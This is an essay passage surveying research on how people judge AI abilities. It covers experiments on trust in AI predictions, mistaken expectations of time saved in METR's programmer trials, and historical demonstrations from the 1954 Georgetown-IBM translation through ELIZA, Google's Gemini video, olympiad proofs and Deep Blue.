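In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) asked whether people judge claims from an AI more critically than claims from a source with no scientific basis. Their 238 participants filled in questionnaires about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. Each participant then read and rated predictions about their future investing, which the researchers had made up and credited some to AI, some to astrology and some to a personality test. Half the participants, chosen at random, received favourable predictions, and the other half received unfavourable ones.

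Women with a bachelor's degree who received favourable predictions, the reference group, rated the AI's prediction an estimated 5.1 out of 7 for validity. Predictions from astrology scored about 0.7 points lower, while those from personality tests scored about the same as the AI's. Whether a prediction was favourable mattered more than its source, as unfavourable predictions scored 1.2 points lower whichever source the researchers had named. Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the predictions convincing, but that holds mainly for favourable ones. When the AI's prediction was unfavourable, the estimate falls to 3.9, just below the middle of the scale.

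People who found the astrological predictions believable also tended to believe the AI's. So did people who believed in the paranormal, and those with the highest scores on the paranormal scale rated the AI's predictions about 1.6 points more believable than those with the lowest. Lee and colleagues interpret this pattern as a kind of "rational superstition", in which people trust AI by intuition more than by checking what it can do. Part of the pattern may arise because some people give high ratings to almost anything. This cannot explain all of it, because people with favourable attitudes to AI rated the AI's predictions more highly, but the effect was much weaker for astrology.

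The researchers had expected analytical thinkers to favour AI over astrology. They measured analytical thinking with questions that have tempting wrong answers and by asking participants how much they enjoy thinking. Thinking style had no clear effect. Each extra point on the combined score went with a rise of 0.13 in the perceived validity of the AI's prediction (95% interval −0.01 to 0.26). If anything, analytical thinkers were slightly more willing to believe a baseless prediction. Careful thinking may not help much when people have no way to find out how a prediction was made.

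### From one correct answer to the next

Users of real AI systems can see which questions the systems get right, but it is hard to know what a correct answer implies about the next question. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of people making this inference. Each time, a person estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, on subjects including law, literature and logic puzzles.

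For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates after seeing the first answer, which is equivalent to giving that answer a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' theorem. The researchers trained a small language model to predict, from the text of the two questions, when people would change their estimates. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a correct one. It also predicted that people would infer little about a hard question from a correct answer to an easy one, but would lose confidence if the answer to the easy one was wrong.

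This is how a teacher might judge a pupil, and it works because human abilities come in a fairly regular order. Someone who can do calculus can almost always add. Language models did not follow that order. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly gave the positions of three football players after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem. It answered a question about income and saving but got a short sum wrong. It correctly stated what the philosopher David Hume thought morality rests on, but failed to identify whether stabbing someone or taking away a child's games was clearly immoral. In each case, seeing the first answer made people more confident that the model would get the second question right.

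A consequence is that a more capable model can serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues measure how well a model performs on the questions that people choose to give it:

success in use = sum over all questions of (share of use × 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong)

They illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can only do arithmetic, and its user notices this and gives it only arithmetic problems, so all its answers are right. The other can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Its user reasonably assumes it can do all three and gives it equal amounts of each, so a third of its answers are wrong. The second model is at least as good as the first at every task, yet it makes more mistakes in use.

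Vafa and colleagues compared eight real models and found that the ranking depended on how heavily mistakes counted. For a user who needed to be only 50% confident before relying on a model, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.57 out of 1, while the weakest model scored 0.47. For a user who needed to be 99% confident, wrong answers counted 99 times as heavily as right ones, and GPT-4 came last. But the gap was very small (0.379 against 0.392 for the best model), and the researchers had estimated people's beliefs with their small language model instead of asking people about each case. The comparison therefore suggests that better models may cause more false confidence, but it doesn't show that the effect is large.

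Other experiments also suggest that people assume abilities go together. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they did not. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises evidence that people can predict fairly well how a person will do on one task from how they did on another, but are much worse at making such predictions for a language model.

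Of the experiments in this section, these come closest to the reasoning that leads from a demonstration to a belief about AGI. A viewer who thinks that a machine capable of proving the Riemann hypothesis must also be able to run a business is judging the machine by what such a proof would imply about a person. Yudkowsky's argument rests instead on the methods behind the proof. A doubter can make the same mistake in reverse by concluding that a model cannot do serious mathematics because it failed at a simple sum. The failures in these experiments come from models released in 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what current models get wrong.

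### How much time people think AI saves

Whether an AI can do a task is a different question from whether using it is quicker. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared people's guesses about speed with times recorded by a hidden timer. Of the 1,237 American adults in the study, 401 predicted how long 24 short tasks would take and 836 did them, either alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The tasks included naming Olympic medallists, giving instructions for boiling an egg and summarising an article.

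People predicted that the AI would save them an average of 69 seconds per task, and that a highly intelligent human helper would save them 17. Overall, the AI saved no measurable time, although it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. People's predictions for working alone were accurate to within a few seconds on average, but tasks with the AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. The worst result was on a logic problem. People expected the AI to save them more than two minutes, but it made them nearly two minutes slower because its long answers were hard to follow.

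The people who made the predictions had not just done the tasks, so this experiment measured expectations rather than memories. Experience did not seem to improve the predictions, since frequent AI users made errors as large as everyone else's. Yu and colleagues suggest that the effort ratings point to a cause. Participants rated working with the AI as less demanding, by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, even when it took just as long. People may remember that AI made a task easier and assume that it also made it faster.

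### METR's trial with experienced programmers

Professional programmers working on their own projects ought to be better judges, because they know the work, have used the tools for many hours and have good reasons to care about their time. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested such programmers in a randomised trial for METR between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

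The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing errors and adding features, which took about two hours each. For each task, they first forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. METR paid them $150 an hour. They recorded their working times and usually their screens.

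Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI. The 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown was very uncertain, but even the low end was far from the developers' estimates. The raw averages showed a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues adjusted this to 19% because the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

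They also described the trial to outside experts and paid them according to the accuracy of their predictions. The 34 economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%, so both groups were further from the result than the developers. The table applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI. The last two rows come from METR's later experiment, described below.

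| Estimate | Change in time with AI | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast, 2025 | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast, 2025 | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast, 2025 | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards, 2025 | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 71 minutes |
| Measured, late 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 49 minutes |
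| Measured, late 2025, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 58 minutes |

The forecasts were mistaken, but someone who knew the results of earlier experiments had good grounds for expecting a speedup. Those experiments had found that AI saved programmers time, though many of them used artificial tasks. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated a saving of about 21%, with a wide margin of error, in a trial with 96 engineers at Google.

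The developers' belief *afterwards* is harder to defend, because by then they had done the work and recorded how long it took. Even so, each developer had only unclear evidence to go on. They averaged about 15 tasks each, the tasks varied in length, and nobody did the same task both with and without AI. They were good at judging which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but, as with the word puzzles, they misjudged the difference AI made.

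Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about when AI would help. They already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge that the work required. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, as did participants in the study by Yu and colleagues, but there was only mixed evidence that Becker's developers accepted slower work because it was easier.

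The trial covered only 16 developers, and the researchers warned that AI might well save time on smaller or less familiar projects. Fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, although those who had were slowed down by a similar amount. The result is good evidence that skilled people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, but it is not a general estimate of how AI affected programmers' speed, even in 2025.

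### Why the slowdown is out of date

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now appeared to be 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included the possibility of no speedup. METR considered these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

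Some people refused to take part. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% said they had held back certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

This distorts the average. If AI would save a developer 18 hours on one task and a few minutes on each of several others, but the developer submits only the smaller savings, the experiment will find that AI makes little difference. METR therefore thought its estimates were probably too low. Lower pay, now $50 an hour, may also have discouraged people from submitting tedious tasks. And it was hard to say how long a task had taken when a developer worked on something else while the AI was running.

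The refusals show that developers valued AI highly, which could be because it saved them a lot of time or because it mainly spared them effort. The developers' own reports aren't reliable enough to tell which, since the 2025 group badly misjudged its own speed.

METR's next study, published in May 2026, relied on such reports. It surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. Their median estimate was that AI let them work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as making an elaborate chart that isn't needed.

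On one of the value questions, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's trial found a slowdown in the period covered by the 2025 estimate, but the two results do not directly contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and the question was about value rather than speed.

METR gives several reasons to suspect that the answers were too high. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group, which may mean that they were better calibrated or that they put too much weight on their own organisation's finding. Seven respondents claimed on two or more questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could inspect published work from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. The sample was also unrepresentative,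 since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to do so.

Despite these problems, the 19% slowdown is not a reliable description of current tools. It came from developers using models released in 2024 and early 2025, and by early 2026 METR believed that developers were probably gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier. The experiment from late 2025 is also dated, because it ended before the models of 2026, which can complete much longer programming tasks on their own. The finding more likely to last is that people's reports of how much AI helps them can be too high or too low, and need checking against measurements.

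### From a tool's usefulness to the date of AGI

All of these experiments concern what AI does for people now, or what they think it is about to do for them. None measured when participants expected AGI to arrive. A programmer who overestimates how much time AI saves can find out by timing similar tasks with and without it, but someone who expects AGI in 2030 must wait years to find out. Slow feedback could make mistakes about timelines last longer, but the experiments did not test this.

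Beliefs about how much AI speeds up work can affect beliefs about when AGI will arrive. If AI is already speeding up AI research, progress may accelerate, and many forecasters watch for signs of this. That is one reason METR measures programmers' productivity. A forecaster who took the survey's threefold speedup at face value could expect AGI too soon. METR suggests that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains instead of relying mainly on workers' own estimates.

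People who overestimate how much today's AI tools help can still underestimate how quickly the tools will improve. In 2025 economists and machine-learning experts expected far too much from AI in METR's trial, yet Todd found that most forecasts from recent years had been too slow.

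## Demonstrations from 1954 to 2026: what was shown and what viewers inferred

The participants in Vafa and colleagues' experiments judged a language model from answers that researchers had picked largely at random, but audiences at a demonstration usually see answers that the machine's makers have picked. These audiences have to guess how the makers chose the tasks, how often the machine fails and how much people helped it, and a wrong guess about any of these can make weak evidence look strong.

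### Sixty sentences of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. IBM had built the system with Georgetown University, and the woman who typed in the sentences knew no Russian. Most of the sentences described processes in organic chemistry, such as making starch from potatoes. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that journalists preferred the few on other subjects, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

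The system had a dictionary of about 250 Russian word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents. Six rules used number codes in the dictionary to select an equivalent and determine whether to swap neighbouring items. For example, the Russian words for "coal" and "angle" share the stem *ugl-*. The program printed "angle" if the ending *-a* followed and "coal" if *-ya* followed.

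IBM and Georgetown were open about how small the system was, and the press reports all mentioned it. But readers could not tell how closely the rules fitted the sentences. Hutchins (2004) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and that nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The dictionary held whole verb forms, so the program never had to work out a verb's ending.

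The demonstration was genuine. The program produced its translations by rule, and with more dictionary entries it could have translated further chemistry sentences of the same patterns. But the team had written the entries and codes for the other subjects specially for the occasion, and the sentences on those subjects impressed journalists most. Reporters took these sentences as samples of a wider ability, although the machine could translate almost nothing else on those subjects.

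Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, encouraged high hopes. He thought that machines might translate important kinds of text within five years, and he predicted that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. This was 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary, with only about 17 times as many rules. But a larger vocabulary contains more words with several meanings, so the rules must cover more choices between meanings.

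The publicity helped to attract money, though not at once. In June 1956 the National Science Foundation gave Georgetown a grant funded by the CIA, and more than 20 researchers started work. They examined the 1954 codes for a few months, then abandoned them.

The 1954 demonstration later misled sceptics too. ALPAC, a committee that the field's funders set up to review progress, reported in 1966 that machine translations still needed human correction. It pointed out that the 1954 sentences had needed no correction, unlike the output of Georgetown's later systems. This comparison made the later, more general systems look like a step backwards, but Hutchins calls it invalid because the early system had to handle only the sentences chosen for it.

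### From a first step to the whole journey

Dostert called the demonstration "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. He was being modest about what the machine could do in 1954, but he took for granted that the work would lead to a translating machine, as the Wrights' flights had led to airliners. Nobody knew then whether six rules for choosing between two words would lead that far.

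Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT appointed in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation, called this reasoning the fallacy of the successful first step. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later made the "first-step fallacy" a central part of his criticism of AI. He illustrated it with his brother Stuart's example of a monkey that climbs a tree and gets closer to the moon, but makes no progress towards landing there.

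A first step is good evidence when the remaining steps resemble it. Researchers can test this by extending the same method and checking whether the work per sentence or task stays manageable. Georgetown's researchers started to do this when they examined the codes, and they decided to use other methods.

Although the inference is fallacious, people can still reach the goal by other methods. In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that no machine could correctly translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. To see that "pen" means a playpen here, the translator has to know that a box does not fit inside a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a machine that much general knowledge. Today's language models translate the sentence easily, so he was wrong to conclude that no method would work, though he was right about the methods of the 1950s.

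### What ELIZA's rules did and what its users added

ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s, shows how much a viewer can contribute to a performance. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes a sample conversation in which the program plays a psychotherapist. Early on, the user types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The script at the end of the paper lets readers trace how the program produced its reply.

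| What the program did | Result |
|---|---|
| Found a comma with no keyword before it, and deleted everything up to the comma | my boyfriend made me come here |
| Swapped "my" for "your" and "me" for "you" | your boyfriend made you come here |
| Took "my" as the keyword and tried its first pattern, "your" followed later by a family word | No match, because "boyfriend" is not on the script's list of family words |
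| Tried the next pattern, "your" followed by anything | Match, with "boyfriend made you come here" as the remainder |
| Filled in the first reply for that pattern, "your" plus the remainder | YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE |

None of these steps used the meaning of "boyfriend". If the user had written "mother" instead, the first pattern would have matched, and the program would have printed a request to hear more about the user's family.

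The keyword "my" also made the program put the same remainder into another template, "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your …", and store the resulting question. Much later, after saying that their father was afraid of everybody, the user typed the word "Bullies." It contained no keyword, so the program printed the oldest stored question, which was about the boyfriend. It would have printed the same question at that point in response to any other input without a keyword, but a reader may think that the program had noticed a link between the father's fears and the boyfriend's behaviour.

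The published conversation seems to have been genuine. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) ran an early version of the original code on a simulated 1960s computer, as described in *ELIZA Reanimated*. With the 1966 script, the program reproduced the conversation except in two places, where this version of the code lacked a feature. It also crashed when someone typed a number, as in "you are 999 today", and readers could not have learned from the published conversation how easily the program could fail.

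Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. The tendency to read understanding into a program's output later became known as the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum had modeled ELIZA's conversations on a psychiatric interview, which encouraged this tendency. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist knows what boats are and has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumptions about the program, which had neither the knowledge nor a reason.

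This was thin evidence about people, because Weizenbaum did not record how many users were fooled, for how long, or what he had told them beforehand. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum had meant ELIZA to be a tool for studying these matters. In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum asked how the initial instructions affect what people believe, and a draft in his archive outlines further experiments, but he never carried them out. Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran a test of that kind in 2023, using three different introductions.

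Shrager also rejects the idea that ELIZA's users were making an abnormal mistake. People constantly fill gaps in what others say, and they could not hold a conversation otherwise. ELIZA, in 1966, was also one of the first things without a mind to answer people in relevant English sentences. Before such programs, only other people had done this, so inferring a mind from such an answer was a reliable habit.

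### From a program's name to its nature

Names can have a similar effect on people who read the code. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that colleagues gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", which he called wishful mnemonics, and then credited the programs with understanding. He suggested replacing such a name with a meaningless label, such as "G0034", to see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that the code understood something. He thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s, had caused needless excitement, and he proposed renaming it the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

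The labels in ELIZA's script make it seem cleverer than it is. The component called MEMORY is a queue of leftover questions, and the category called BELIEF is a list of four verbs, "feel", "think", "believe" and "wish".

McDermott's test has people judge a program by what it does instead of what it is called, though a grand name may still turn out to fit. In 1954, newspapers called IBM's computer an "electronic brain" and a "robot brain", which gave readers a reason to expect general ability before they had seen any translations.

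### Google's edited video and the best run

In December 2023 Google released a video to introduce its new AI model, Gemini. A person drew pictures, moved objects and asked questions aloud, and Gemini appeared to watch and answer at once. The video had 1.6 million views when the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that the model had not responded to speech or moving pictures. Google's staff had given it still frames from the footage and typed prompts.

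Google had disclosed some of this. It stated in the video's description that it had sped up the responses, and it explained in a blog post published at the same time how staff had prompted the model. In the video, Gemini seems to recognise the game of rock, paper, scissors from a hand changing shape. The prompt in the blog post contained pictures of all three hand shapes and a hint that this was a game. Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a vice president at Google, defended the video as "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real. The individual answers were real, but they were not evidence that the model could follow live events, which is what viewers had inferred. Google did later build this ability, and by 2025 its Gemini app could hold a spoken conversation about live video from a phone's camera.

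Assembly Magazine adds that the researchers edited together successful responses. How many failures they left out is unknown, but simple arithmetic shows why it matters. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system that succeeds 30% of the time fails ten times in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so someone who films ten tries has about a 97% chance of having a success to show. Editing matters even more when a video shows several tasks. The table compares a video of five tasks filmed in one take with one whose makers filmed each task ten times and kept the best attempt.

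| Success rate on each try | At least one success in ten tries | Five successes in one take | Five successes, with ten tries at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.001% | 12% |
| 30% | 97% | 0.2% | 87% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 59% | Almost 100% |

A system with a 30% success rate would almost never complete all five tasks in one take. An edited video could usually show it completing all five, and could look the same as a video of a system that succeeds 90% of the time.

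A success picked from several tries is much weaker evidence of a system's reliability than a success on a single try agreed in advance. Suppose a viewer wants to know whether a system succeeds 90% or 30% of the time. A success on a single try is three times as likely with the better system, a likelihood ratio of 3. For a success picked from ten tries, the ratio is only about 1.03, so it hardly helps the viewer decide. Viewers who treat the best run as typical are mistaken, but the run does show that success is possible, which can be important news if people had thought that no machine could do the task at all.

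### From performance to competence

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks described a related mistake, in which viewers saw a machine perform a task and assumed it had the general competence a person would need to do the same. A person who can say that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park can also say what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one and whether it is good to eat. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but answer none of those questions.

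One can answer this objection by testing the other abilities directly. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft did this with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They gave it unusual combinations of tasks so that it could not simply repeat text from its training data. For example, they asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams, to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to describe how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of AGI.

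This was much better evidence of general ability than the Georgetown sentences, because it covered mathematics, programming, law, medicine and other fields. But Bubeck and colleagues also reported that the model was right only 58% of the time when it had to give an immediate answer to calculations such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, though it did far better when it wrote out the steps.

But most of the evidence was single examples that the researchers had chosen, and they called their own approach subjective and informal. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. Outsiders did not know what text the model had been trained on, and they could not repeat the tests because the public version of GPT-4 was different. A reader could reasonably conclude that GPT-4 had an unusually wide range of abilities, but could not tell how reliable each one was.

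The paper's list of weaknesses also needed careful reading, because a failure by one model does not show, without further argument, that its successors will fail too. The list included planning, which a doubter might have taken as a limit of language models in general. The models that METR tested three years later could complete many long software tasks on their own.

### A medal that some specialists would not accept

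Mathematics competitions have also produced a result that held up when doubters challenged it. In 2024 Google DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry, a system for solving school-olympiad geometry problems, as a milestone towards AGI. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, replied that logic programs could prove the theorems of Euclidean geometry since the 1950s, and that a very fast geometry solver was still far from AGI. The objection was fair, because AlphaGeometry was built for a single subject.

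In July 2025 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The model had written its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits and without using other software. Three former medallists marked the proofs for OpenAI and gave them 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

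Some specialists did not accept the gold-medal claim. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing results when each company chose its own test conditions. Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that nobody could claim a medal without using the organisers' marking scheme, which was not public, and that losing one point would reduce gold to silver. Luong worked for a competitor, but he was right about the marking.

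Two days later Luong's own team announced the same score for a version of Gemini, and this time the contest's official markers had graded the proofs. A week after that, a start-up called Harmonic released solutions, checked in Lean, to the same five problems. OpenAI had published its proofs, and its score was not overturned.

The doubters had asked for the right evidence, and it supported the claim when it arrived. The contest was informative because its organisers had written new problems that nobody could have trained a model on. It showed less about reliability, since six problems are too few to estimate how often a system would solve similar ones.

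### Maps in a network that had learned nothing

Researchers can over-read their own results much as audiences do. In October 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT reported that language models had learned maps of the world. They gave Llama-2 place names and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. They then fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The predictions for places not used in the fitting formed a recognisable map.

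The finding spread quickly on social media, where many people took it as proof that language models do more than imitate patterns in text. Marcus criticised it at once, and a later version of the paper made more careful claims. Altmeyer and colleagues then asked whether such a map is surprising.

They took places from the same data set, limited to countries in football's top ten, and gave a small neural network a list of numbers about each one. Many of the numbers were random, but two were blurred versions of the place's coordinates:

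input = 0.5 × true coordinate + 0.5 × random noise

This network was never trained, so its connections kept their random starting values and it had learned nothing about geography. Even so, a linear probe on its activations placed the held-out locations roughly where they belonged on a map. A random network scrambles the information in its inputs without destroying it, and a probe can recover much of it.

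This experiment estimates the denominator of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem, the probability of finding a map if the network understood nothing. Altmeyer and colleagues complain that AI researchers often ask only whether a result fits their hypothesis, not how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were false. Their experiment shows that reading a map out of a network's activations is not enough to prove that the network understands geography.

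The untrained network's result does not show that Llama-2's map was equally trivial, because the two networks started with different information. The untrained network received blurred coordinates, with so little noise that doubling them gives the true values to within a few degrees in most cases. Llama-2 received only place names. The letters of "Lagos" don't give the city's longitude, so a probe that places Lagos correctly must draw on something the model learned in training. Altmeyer and colleagues accept that the training data probably contained coordinates or facts closely related to them. A more direct control would be to test whether a probe could still recover the map from an untrained copy of Llama-2 given the same place names.

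A second experiment tested what a probe responds to. The researchers fitted probes to predict inflation from the activations of a language model that others had trained on statements by the US Federal Reserve. They then wrote sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds, including one about the danger of drifting into "dovelation". The probes predicted higher inflation after sentences about more birds and lower inflation after sentences about fewer, though the effect was somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices.

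Altmeyer and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was reacting to wording and did not understand the economy. The result is good evidence that the probe could not distinguish birds from prices, but it does not show that the model couldn't. The probe had been fitted only to text about the economy, so nothing in its training required it to use whatever distinguishes the two subjects. The weaker effect for birds suggests that the model's activations did differ.

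It is easier to test whether a model uses such a map by changing the map. If altering the activations that encode location also alters the model's answers about places, the map plays some part in producing those answers. Yida Chen and colleagues tried this with two smaller language models in *More than Correlation* (2023). Altering the models' representations of space affected how well they predicted the next word and performed a task that required geographical knowledge. This supports the reply that trained models hold something richer than a random network does, but knowing where places are is far short of the general intelligence that some readers saw in the original maps.

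### What makes a demonstration informative

New tasks are the most direct way to check whether a system has been fitted to its own demonstration. A visitor to IBM in 1954 could have learned more by testing the system on one Russian sentence of their own than by seeing it translate all 60 on the programme. It is harder to be sure that a task is new to a language model, because companies rarely publish their training data and popular test questions soon spread across the internet. Tasks written after a model has finished training, like the olympiad problems, avoid this difficulty.

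People running a demonstration should also decide in advance how many tries to count, and report all of them. A short record can leave a lot of doubt even if it is perfect. A system that succeeds 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten successes out of ten could still come from a system that fails about one time in four. After 100 successes out of 100, the same reasoning puts the success rate at 97% or more. These figures apply only to tasks like the ones in the test. Testing the Georgetown system on a hundred chemistry sentences would not have shown how well it translated sentences about politics.

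Independent checking is most useful when outsiders can operate the system and choose what to ask it. Weizenbaum made this possible in part by publishing ELIZA's script, which programmers soon used to build their own copies. Google's blog post explained what the Gemini video had left out, but readers had to rely on Google's account. Outside checkers can also be too easily satisfied, as the commission that examined Clever Hans was.

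Selecting the best run doesn't undermine a machine-checked proof, as it does other demonstrations. If an AI system produces 999 faulty proofs and one correct one, the theorem is still true, and a program such as Lean can identify the correct proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did for the Riemann hypothesis.

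Such a check shows whether the proof is right, but not how it was found. The code Alpöge released does not show how many approaches failed first, how often he had to redirect Claude, or whether the same method would work on the next problem. Those facts matter for judging how close AI is to doing research on its own, but outsiders could establish them only from a full record of the attempts.

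## Evidence on the opposite error: discounting what machines achieve

When a machine does something that seemed to need a mind, a viewer can credit the machine with a mind or decide that the task never needed one. The second reaction is called the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described how people stop counting a solution as evidence of intelligence once AI has found it, while other fields absorb the method, which leaves AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. In 2002 Rodney Brooks, who later warned against reading general competence into a single performance, observed that people who understand how a system works tend to call it "just computation".

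### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the first article on the subject. He wrote that people generally thought skilful play required thinking, so a successful program would force them either to admit that machines might think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

Some researchers expected computer chess to reveal a great deal about intelligence. In 1973 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (quoted in Ensmenger, 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*). In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He expected that any program able to do so would have general intelligence, and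 might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*).

In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won its first game against Garry Kasparov, though it lost the match. Kasparov wrote in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he first glimpsed artificial intelligence when the computer offered him a pawn, "a wonderful and extremely human move". *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, in The Spokesman-Review, quoted others who disagreed about whether Deep Blue was thinking. Simon said he would call what it did thinking, while the philosopher John Searle compared it to a pocket calculator. Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

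Only one of these three had changed his standard. Simon had treated chess as a test of thinking and now counted the test as passed. Searle had already written a book against the possibility of mechanical thought, so he had no reason to change his view because of a chess result. People who complain that "we" keep moving the goalposts often group together people who never agreed on a standard.

When Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch, many commentators denied that it had any intelligence, because it searched "blindly" through about 200 million sequences of moves a second. IBM encouraged a similar view. According to *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the company contrasted Kasparov's insight with a machine that merely generated possibilities, and promised that the same kind of computer would help run traffic control systems.

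Drew McDermott, who had mocked his colleagues' grand program names in 1976, agreed with the commentators that Deep Blue was unintelligent, but thought their reason was wrong. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) argued that the machine was unintelligent because it was narrow, and could not even hold a conversation about the game it had just won. He did not think its reliance on blind steps proved anything, because any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. A single neuron in Kasparov's brain understood no chess either. Someone who stops calling a machine intelligent whenever its steps become visible could never apply the word to a machine that people understood.

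### When revising a standard is learning

Hofstadter's change of mind is easier to defend than it looks. He had thought it nearly impossible for a program without general intelligence to play chess at champion level. Then Deep Blue did, and there was separate evidence that it could do little else. Davis pointed out, for example, that it could not answer "What is checkmate?" The sensible conclusion was that chess had never required general intelligence. Ensmenger's history supports this, since he finds that the search methods that won tournaments produced few insights into anything else.

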